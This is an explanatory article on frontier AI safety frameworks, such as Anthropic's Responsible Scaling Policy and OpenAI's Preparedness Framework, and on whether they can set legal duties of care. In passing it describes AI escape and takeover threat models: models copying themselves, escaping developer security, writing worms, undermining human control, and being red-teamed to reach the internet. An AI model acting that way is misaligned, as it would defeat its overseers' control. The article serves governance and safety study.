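# Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Their Use as a Basis for Legal Duties

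## What these frameworks are and what a legal duty of care requires

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections the developer will have in place if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 eleven other companies had followed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies.

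Companies adopted the early frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic still called its own a "voluntary framework" when it issued a third version in 2026. But a 2025 California statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If a model does serious harm and the victims sue, courts may also have to decide whether a document that a company writes, judges and amends itself can supply the content of a legal duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others.

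### The parts of a framework

A framework starts from threat models, which are accounts of how an AI model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's framework, for example, describes an attacker who uses a model to carry out an entire break-in to a fully patched corporate network, for much less than criminals charge for the same service. The most common threats in METR's comparison are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to oversee it. Coverage of other threats varies a good deal. Google DeepMind's framework includes models that manipulate people or undermine human control, while the framework from Cohere, which sells to businesses, deals mostly with risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

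A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets one where a model would give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards making a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold is part of an if-then commitment, in which the company promises to have specific safeguards in place before it further develops or releases a model with that capability. Anthropic has grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens.

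Companies run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, but these are easy to run badly. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score low on a pathogen test even if it could answer them. Careful evaluators therefore test a version that does not refuse, give it the tools an attacker would have, and put effort into the prompts. OpenAI's framework treats even the results of careful testing as a lower bound on the capabilities people may later elicit from the model.

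Some frameworks tie the timing of these tests to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

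Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a company can calculate it before testing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kierans, Rittichier et al., *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the scientific assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, though, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute.

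A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Some safeguards protect the model weights, which are the parameter values after training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and train it to stop refusing requests. Other safeguards control how customers use the model. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers), watch for suspicious accounts, or restrict access to people they have vetted. METR points out that these deployment safeguards only work while the developer keeps control of the weights.

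Developers test their safeguards by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking them. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, the tricks that bypass a model's protections. It had also set a goal of building an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as those outsiders combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked that goal as complete in October 2026. Red-teaming can also target containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems.

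The developer then applies a decision rule to the findings to determine whether it may proceed. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which the company has since replaced, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was done. Such rules can also apply well before release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for their work, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its highest threshold, "Critical". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that threshold, in cybersecurity.

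The governance provisions specify who applies the rule. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist. At Naver, a Korean internet company, the board decides.

Finally, an amendment clause covers changes to the framework. Anthropic's 2025 version required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes and the board to approve them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Amendments can tighten a framework, as in April 2026, when Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, the periodic assessments of overall risk that Anthropic has required of itself since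 February 2026. Amendments can also loosen a framework, and Microsoft's allows for scientific advances that "remove the need for existing requirements". OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), so the OpenAI thresholds and procedures that METR collected may not last.

Not every framework is complete. In December 2025 METR checked the twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, and six of the twelve had all nine:

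| Part | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Effort to draw out full capabilities in tests | 7 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies expect to revise their frameworks. Four of them give no conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

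### An invented model, from test result to release

Suppose a company, Northlake, has just trained a model, Heron 2, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the 1.5 × 10^25 used for Heron 1. Northlake's framework resembles Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) is enough to require a full assessment.

The biology team starts with a copy of Heron 2 that does not refuse anything. It answers laboratory questions better than most biologists, but the threshold is about helping people with only basic scientific training, so the team runs a trial. Sixty science graduates each draft a plan for producing a known pathogen, half with Heron 2 and half with only the internet. Experts mark the plans, and on average the internet group gets 24% of the essential steps right and the Heron group gets 51%.

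Northlake's threshold is the ability to "significantly help" such people, with no number attached. Some of the team think doubling the score is obviously significant, while others point out that none of the sixty plans would have worked. Nobody can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so Northlake treats it as if it has.

This triggers the stronger safeguards. Northlake adds classifiers and hires red-teamers, who spend three weeks on the system and find one jailbreak that works reliably. The engineers patch it, and a second round of testing finds none as reliable. The framework also calls for weights that criminal groups and employees could not easily steal, but an audit finds that two hundred staff can copy them. A proper fix will take two months. The framework permits interim measures that give the same level of assurance, so the chief executive and the safety officer approve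 moving the weights to an isolated network, which takes nine days. Northlake then puts Heron 2 on sale and publishes a summary of the tests.

Northlake followed its framework at every step, but its own staff had to decide what "significantly" meant, whether three weeks of red-teaming was enough, and whether the isolated network was as good as the controls it replaced. They worked for a company that wanted to sell the model, and reasonable people could have decided each question differently.

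### Negligence

Suppose an attacker gets Heron 2 to write a computer worm, the worm destroys a hospital's records and equipment, and the hospital sues Northlake. In the United States and other common-law countries, the hospital would most likely claim negligence, which is part of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. To win, it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

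The question of duty is whether Northlake had to take any care to avoid harming the hospital. By default it did. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, with or without a contract between them.

Breach means that Northlake took less care than the law required. To decide this, courts consider, among other things, how much weight to give to what the rest of the industry does. Much of the legal argument about frameworks is about that question.

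To prove factual causation, the hospital has to show that the attack would not have happened, or would not have done this damage, if Northlake had been careful. That is difficult if the attacker could have written the same worm without Heron 2. Legal causation depends mostly on foreseeability. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend of not holding defendants liable when a third party misuses their product in a way they could not have foreseen. AI developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse, since many of them have publicly acknowledged the danger of serious misuse. But foreseeability is flexible, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

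Damage means a loss that the law recognises, which in ordinary negligence is usually injury to people or property. The wrecked equipment counts, but election interference or a general decline in the quality of public information mostly would not.

Negligence law has serious limits, particularly for catastrophic risk. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages adds no further deterrence once the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Victims may never learn that an AI system was involved. Cases can take years, and most viable claims settle before a judge rules on them. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. They thought frontier AI could conceivably fall under strict liability, which makes defendants pay even if they were careful. Strict liability covers activities like storing explosives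 in populated areas, but courts are slow to add new ones.

The duty of care is the obligation to be careful, and the standard of care is how careful one has to be. A driver always owes pedestrians a duty of care, and the standard is how careful the driver must be in, say, fog outside a school. The two are easily confused, even in official drafts. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, abandoned in 2025, defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct", as Kierans and colleagues quote it. The distinction matters here because frameworks are mainly relevant to the standard. It is much easier to establish that Northlake owed the hospital some care than to decide whether that care included another month of red-teaming, a question a framework might help answer.

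### Duties from statutes

The negligence duty is a common-law duty that judges made case by case, mostly after someone had suffered harm. Legislators can also create duties by statute. These can apply before anything goes wrong, and officials can enforce them without waiting for a victim to sue. SB 53's requirement to write and follow a framework is one such duty.

The two kinds of duty affect each other. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat the breach of a safety statute as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance helps the defendant less, because courts usually regard it as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. A legislature can change that with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions.

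Legislators also have to choose what kind of rule to write. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure a firm must take, such as fitting airbags in cars. A performance rule sets the result and lets the firm choose the method, such as a limit on a power station's sulphur dioxide emissions. Management-based regulation requires a firm to write and follow a risk plan, but lets the firm choose the measures in it. American seafood processors, for instance, must identify where contamination could occur, write down their controls and follow them.

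In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) sort regulation by how specific it is, from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to detailed rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Detailed rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave everyone less sure of what the law requires. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and adding rules over time. They assume that regulators currently know too little to write good detailed rules but could still judge whether a company's own practices are adequate. If that assumption is wrong, they say, a more rule-heavy approach might be better.

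A duty to write and follow a safety framework is management-based regulation. It draws on the company's knowledge of its own models, which is usually greater than the regulator's. But a company can produce the paperwork and still miss the hazard. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A company's framework also may not cover everything a statute requires. Anthropic says the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* may serve some regulatory requirements, and it plans to address the others in separate documents.

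### Three questions about frameworks and the law

People who ask whether a safety framework could be legally binding may mean any of three questions. Different institutions decide these questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

1. Can a framework be the template for a statute? Legislators decide this one. They could copy the structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards into law, with or without the levels that companies chose for themselves.
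2. Can a framework be evidence of reasonable care in court? This comes up after harm, in a case like the hospital's, when a judge or jury has to decide whether the developer was careful enough. The framework at issue might be the developer's own or a competitor's.
3. Can anyone hold a company to its framework as a promise? Here the complaint is that the company said it would do something and did not do it, whether or not the thing was reasonable and whether or not anyone got hurt. The answer depends on who relied on the promise, which law gives them a claim, and what the amendment clause allowed the company to change beforehand.

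## 2023: the first policies and the dispute over their purpose

### Where the conditional promise came from

METR, then a team called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked both for the framework behind it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general proposal a week later. At that time the term meant any policy of this kind, not only Anthropic's.

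A responsible scaling policy (RSP), as METR defined it, specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up. The proposal had most of the parts of today's frameworks, and METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer was keeping its promises.

METR illustrates the logic with an example about biological weapons. If a developer cannot stop users from getting a model's help with such a weapon, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot stop thieves from taking the weights, it should protect them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security improves. Both company policies published in 2023 make a similar distinction between the safeguards needed to release a model and the security needed to continue development.

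Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the proposal, restated it as a general if-then commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the trigger is a model that could coach someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

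The promise was attractive because people who disagreed about AI could all accept it. Someone who expects a model to trigger the promise next year will think it will force serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks no such model will ever exist will expect to pay only for a few tests. METR had made the same argument about people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry.

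This approach works only if the tests are reliable, a condition METR itself stated. Tests that miss a dangerous ability leave the worried side unprotected, and false alarms cause delays that the sceptics never thought necessary. Karnofsky accepted that nobody will ever fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent will probably never find this approach cautious enough. The two sides also still have to agree on the trigger and the safeguards. They can fairly easily agree that some ability would call for some safeguard, but it is much harder to agree that the trigger should be a 10% chance of success rather than 1%.

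METR also allowed an exception for competition. A developer could keep scaling in some circumstances if it believed that its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy

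Anthropic's first policy covered only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Each level had one set of measures for storing a model's weights and another for letting anyone use the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

| Level | Abilities | Measures for storing the weights | Measures for use |
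|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 | Refusal training, usage rules, channels for reporting problems |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that makes theft expensive for states; tests for ASL-4 | Red-teaming by world-class experts that finds no route to catastrophic misuse; automated detection |
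| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this level before training an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic defined the autonomy threshold for ASL-3 quite precisely, using five sample tasks that it expected to replace. Each was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One required the model to write a computer worm that would spread to machines with almost no defenses and keep running there as a language-model agent. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

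The misuse threshold had no such numbers. A model reached it if access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic said it was still working with biosecurity experts to define this, and that experts disagreed even about how large an increase in risk would be meaningful.

Anthropic deliberately excluded other companies' language models from this baseline, so a competitor's model that already posed a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for Claude to pose one. A developer disputing causation in a negligence case might well want to argue the opposite.

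Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests were meant to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

The buffer had to be larger than the interval so that a test would raise the alarm before the model became dangerous. If the alarm point is T, the danger point is 6T. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below T and finds nothing, and the next test, just below 4T, raises the alarm. The model would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous, so training can continue for a while as the evaluators finish their work. With an eightfold interval, the next test could come at nearly 8T, well past the danger point.

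The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on someone being able to identify the point at which a model that hasn't been built yet would become dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's capabilities.

If a test did raise the alarm, the next step depended on whether the safeguards for storing the weights were ready. If they were, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they were not, it would pause training and analyse the risk, with these possible outcomes:

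- The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level. Anthropic writes a better test, updates the policy and resumes.
- The model is close to the next level. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its storage safeguards in place.
- The model has already passed the next level. Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and senior staff consider deleting them.

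Anthropic also had a procedure for a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. The company would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

This was a real commitment to pause, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. (It withdrew the commitment in its 2026 rewrite.) But Anthropic itself decided whether its test had been too cautious, and a company that has just stopped an expensive training run has an obvious reason to decide that it had. The main checks were internal, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer's quarterly reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

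Anthropic's exception for competition was narrower than METR's. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "beta" version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk and rated each one low, medium, high or critical. The upper two levels mattered most:

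| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training make a known one | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all make a known one, or does all the engineering itself |
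| Persuasion | As persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Autonomy | Does open-ended AI research tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research with no human help |

OpenAI rated each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. For example, a model that could help a biology undergraduate make a known pathogen would be rated high. OpenAI could release it if filters brought the risk down to medium, and otherwise had to keep it in-house but could go on training it. If a model's rating stayed critical even with safeguards, OpenAI had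 to stop developing it, except to make it safer.

The rating before safeguards still determined how well OpenAI had to protect the weights, but the limits on release and development depended on the rating after safeguards. Those limits therefore relied heavily on OpenAI's own judgement that its safeguards worked. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted customers might be enough. Anthropic's levels instead depended on the model's underlying abilities, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not lower its level.

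OpenAI would test more often than Anthropic. It would run tests before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled. It promised independent audits of its ratings as often as its internal Safety Advisory Group decided, or when its leadership or board asked for one. The board could overrule the chief executive's decisions.

Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, stressed in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that "we really need to have science". There was little science yet on which to base the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the document describes its own thresholds as speculative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very glad that the document existed and found it better than he had expected. But he considered it vague in places and its critical thresholds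 too high. He thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the metrics.

### Pause, risk management or first draft of a law?

By then people who worked on AI safety had been arguing for two months about what such policies were for. Much of the argument took place on the forum LessWrong, where an index page by the user elifland, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), lists the main posts.

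In *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted on 14 October, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger addressed people who wanted an outright pause in AI development. He argued that the pause campaign had no coherent policy to offer, while RSPs were a concrete proposal and essentially a necessary first step. Under an RSP, a company may scale up only if its evaluation results allow it. He also thought the policies' success could depend on public support, so he wanted people who feared AI to back them.

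Version 1.0 partly supports him. A campaign to "pause AI" has to explain what would end the pause, and Anthropic's policy specified that training could resume once the safeguards for the next level were in place. But a pause would start only if a test detected the danger, and Anthropic ran the tests. It was also unclear whether the company would go through with a pause. A reader responding to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* later wrote that Anthropic probably would not stop and wait for its safeguards to be good enough for more powerful models, whatever people had taken its statements to mean.

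In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, objected instead that the policies did not quantify risk and skipped the methods other industries had established for managing it. In a field like nuclear power, someone first decides how much risk is tolerable. Engineers then estimate how likely each kind of accident is and add safeguards until the estimate is below the limit. Anthropic described what a model could do and attached a list of safeguards to that description. The word "substantially" left unclear whether the company would tolerate a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year.

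That is a fair description of version 1.0, and it is a serious problem for anyone using such a policy to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The best reply is that any figure in 2023 would have been a guess. Reactor engineers have decades of data on pump and valve failures, but no AI model had caused a catastrophe, and the experts disagreed about how one might happen. Campos could answer that a company deciding to go ahead is making that guess anyway, and that writing it down at least lets others dispute it.

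In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that the policies were worth having but were no substitute for regulation. His view carried some weight because METR credited him with much of the thinking behind RSPs. The worry was that governments would see the voluntary policies and decide to leave the matter to the companies.

METR changed its own proposal in response to this worry. The original opening, which survives in a LessWrong copy of the ARC Evals page, described RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. On 26 October METR replaced it with a warning that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and added that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried about people treating RSPs as a substitute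 for regulation, and conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. METR's staff disagreed among themselves on both questions.

METR thought RSPs could help regulators. Companies would learn which tests and safeguards were practical, and governments could later borrow the methods and hire the people who had used them. It expected outsiders to ask for higher standards than the companies had set for themselves. Karnofsky put this more strongly in 2024, writing that developers "should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves". He hoped formal standards and outside audits would come within a year or two and that regulation would follow.

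A company in court may want to argue that it took reasonable care because it followed its framework. That argument would be harder to sustain if the people who designed these frameworks testified, because they expected regulators to demand more than the frameworks required.

### What the British government asked for

Before hosting an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies. On 27 October it released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of good practices to help people judge those policies. The first of its nine headings was "responsible capability scaling", and others included protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. None of the practices were mandatory. The government described the list as a menu and said the companies were best placed to decide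 which parts applied to them.

On responsible scaling, the government asked for much of what METR had proposed, including thresholds set in advance, safeguards tied to each threshold, and preparations to pause. It went further in some places, for example by saying that thresholds should rest on observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Version 1.0's misuse threshold clearly did not meet that standard. The government also acknowledged that no fixed set of tests was likely to catch every risk reliably.

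It also suggested that companies consult outsiders, including governments, when setting thresholds. Companies should, it proposed, inform the authorities when a model crossed a threshold, and again before release, after adding safeguards and reassessing the remaining risk. It offered "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase used in British workplace-safety law, as one possible standard for accepting that risk. This was an early hint of how a company's policy might connect to an ordinary legal duty.

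A few months later, in *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, checked Anthropic's policy against this list. They started with the 27 detailed recommendations on responsible scaling. Four researchers each chose the six they considered essential, and the group kept those that at least two had chosen. After merging two that overlapped, they had seven.

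Anthropic did well on several of the seven. Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised its commitment to pause and its requirement that some safeguards achieve a result. For ASL-3, red-teaming met the requirement only if experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model.

The researchers were less happy with Anthropic's plans for outside scrutiny. Anthropic mentioned consulting governments about a danger only for emergencies in which it might want to loosen its own rules. It planned no external audits until ASL-4, while the researchers wanted outsiders to verify its test results at ASL-3 or sooner.

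Their biggest criticism, which was close to Campos's, was that the thresholds were too vague to verify, and they proposed numerical ones instead. Other industries set limits on "societal risk", the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people at once. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the highest chance regulators would tolerate ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year, a British limit from 1991, to 1 in 10 billion a year, the Czech limit for hazardous facilities. Regulators usually treated a risk as broadly acceptable when it was 100 times lower than their maximum.

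The researchers tentatively suggested setting the ASL-4 threshold somewhere in that range and the ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower. With the loosest limit, a model would need ASL-4 safeguards if, without any safeguards, it created more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of such a catastrophe, and ASL-3 safeguards if that chance were more than 1 in a million.

By comparison, Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 looked very permissive. One sign of an ASL-4 model was that AI had become the main source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from all other sources. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people was above 1% a year. On that reading, the risk from AI could grow to 100 times the loosest industrial limit before ASL-4 applied.

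A relative threshold also moves when the non-AI risk changes. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, AI would have to become ten times more dangerous to reach ASL-4. If better biosecurity cut the risk, a model could reach ASL-4 without having changed. And because estimates of the non-AI risk vary so much, an unscrupulous company could choose whichever estimate suited it.

The case against relative thresholds is convincing, but the proposed numbers also have problems. Nobody in 2024 could tell a model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The researchers acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure and recommended keeping qualitative thresholds as well. They also applied the borrowed limits differently from how other industries use them. A limit for a chemical plant normally applies to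 the risk that remains when its safety systems are working, but the researchers applied theirs to a model without safeguards, to decide which safeguards it needed. The limits might work better as a test of whether a model with its safeguards in place is safe enough to release.

Even the choice of a number is contentious, because the strictest limit in Anderson-Samways and colleagues' range is a million times lower than the loosest. Setting the limit means deciding how much danger the public should have to live with, and they thought a government agency or an industry body should eventually make that decision for all the companies.

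## 2024 to early 2025: how thresholds and safeguards were written

### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, during the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had promised to publish safety frameworks. The American signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). All sixteen had until the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish them.

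The main promise concerned "intolerable" risk. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy, each organisation would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The organisation would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples. It would continue with a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

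This was a stronger promise than most of these companies had made before, but each company still decided what was intolerable, though it was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its own government "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why. A note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so.

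In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. METR listed nothing from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

The Seoul text left the companies to decide what a threshold or an adequate safeguard meant in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started work on their frameworks before the others, and those frameworks show how much discretion the companies had.

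### Anthropic separates thresholds from safeguards

Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy with version 2.0 in October 2024 and amended it twice in the spring of 2025. In the original, an AI Safety Level was both a category of model and a set of protections. From version 2.0 on, the term covers only the protections. A capability threshold determines when Anthropic must strengthen those protections, and a separate list of required safeguards determines how. One threshold can therefore require better security without requiring stricter controls on customers.

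Anthropic's version 2.2, of May 2025, has four thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 protections for both deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 protections for both, not yet defined |
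| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from a model with misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and a similar written case |

Anthropic put a number on "dramatically". It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used for leading models grew 4.2 times a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training a factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35 times a year. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it causes two years of such progress in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. This figure is uncertain because the factor of 3 is an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550.

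There is no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing them, partly because the same abilities might help defenders.

Anthropic also dropped version 1.0's sixfold safety buffer and its practice of fixing tests in advance, explaining that the science was not mature enough to support a precise buffer and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now has to make a positive case that a model is far enough below every threshold. To do this, it must map the likely routes to harm, run tests that would reveal the skills a model would need to follow them, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast whether the results will change before the next round of testing. If it cannot make the case, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold.

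A written case is better science than a fixed test, which may miss a new danger or flag a harmless skill. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is convincing, whereas anyone can see whether a model passed half of five tasks. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

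The ASL-3 deployment standard mostly specifies the results that safeguards must achieve. Anthropic must build several layers of defence, watch for misuse and fix jailbreaks quickly. Red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. This wording allows an occasional success, whereas the 2023 version required that expert testers find no route to catastrophic misuse. Anthropic set no number of testing hours and no pass mark, because it thought the right mark would depend on how fast it could detect and repair a breach. It noted that a model whose weights anyone can download might never pass.

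The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop thieves such as criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. States that single out Anthropic are out of scope, as are about ten other groups with comparable skills. Anthropic expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on meeting the standard.

Two of the 2025 amendments narrowed the policy. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before it built a model of the level below, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, the month it first switched on the ASL-3 protections, it removed "sophisticated" insiders from the threats covered by the security standard. It defined these insiders as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. They are the employees best placed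 to steal a model, but Anthropic judged that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify protecting against them.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI issued the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025. The new version dropped the low and medium ratings, which had no practical role, and kept two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route to such harm with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

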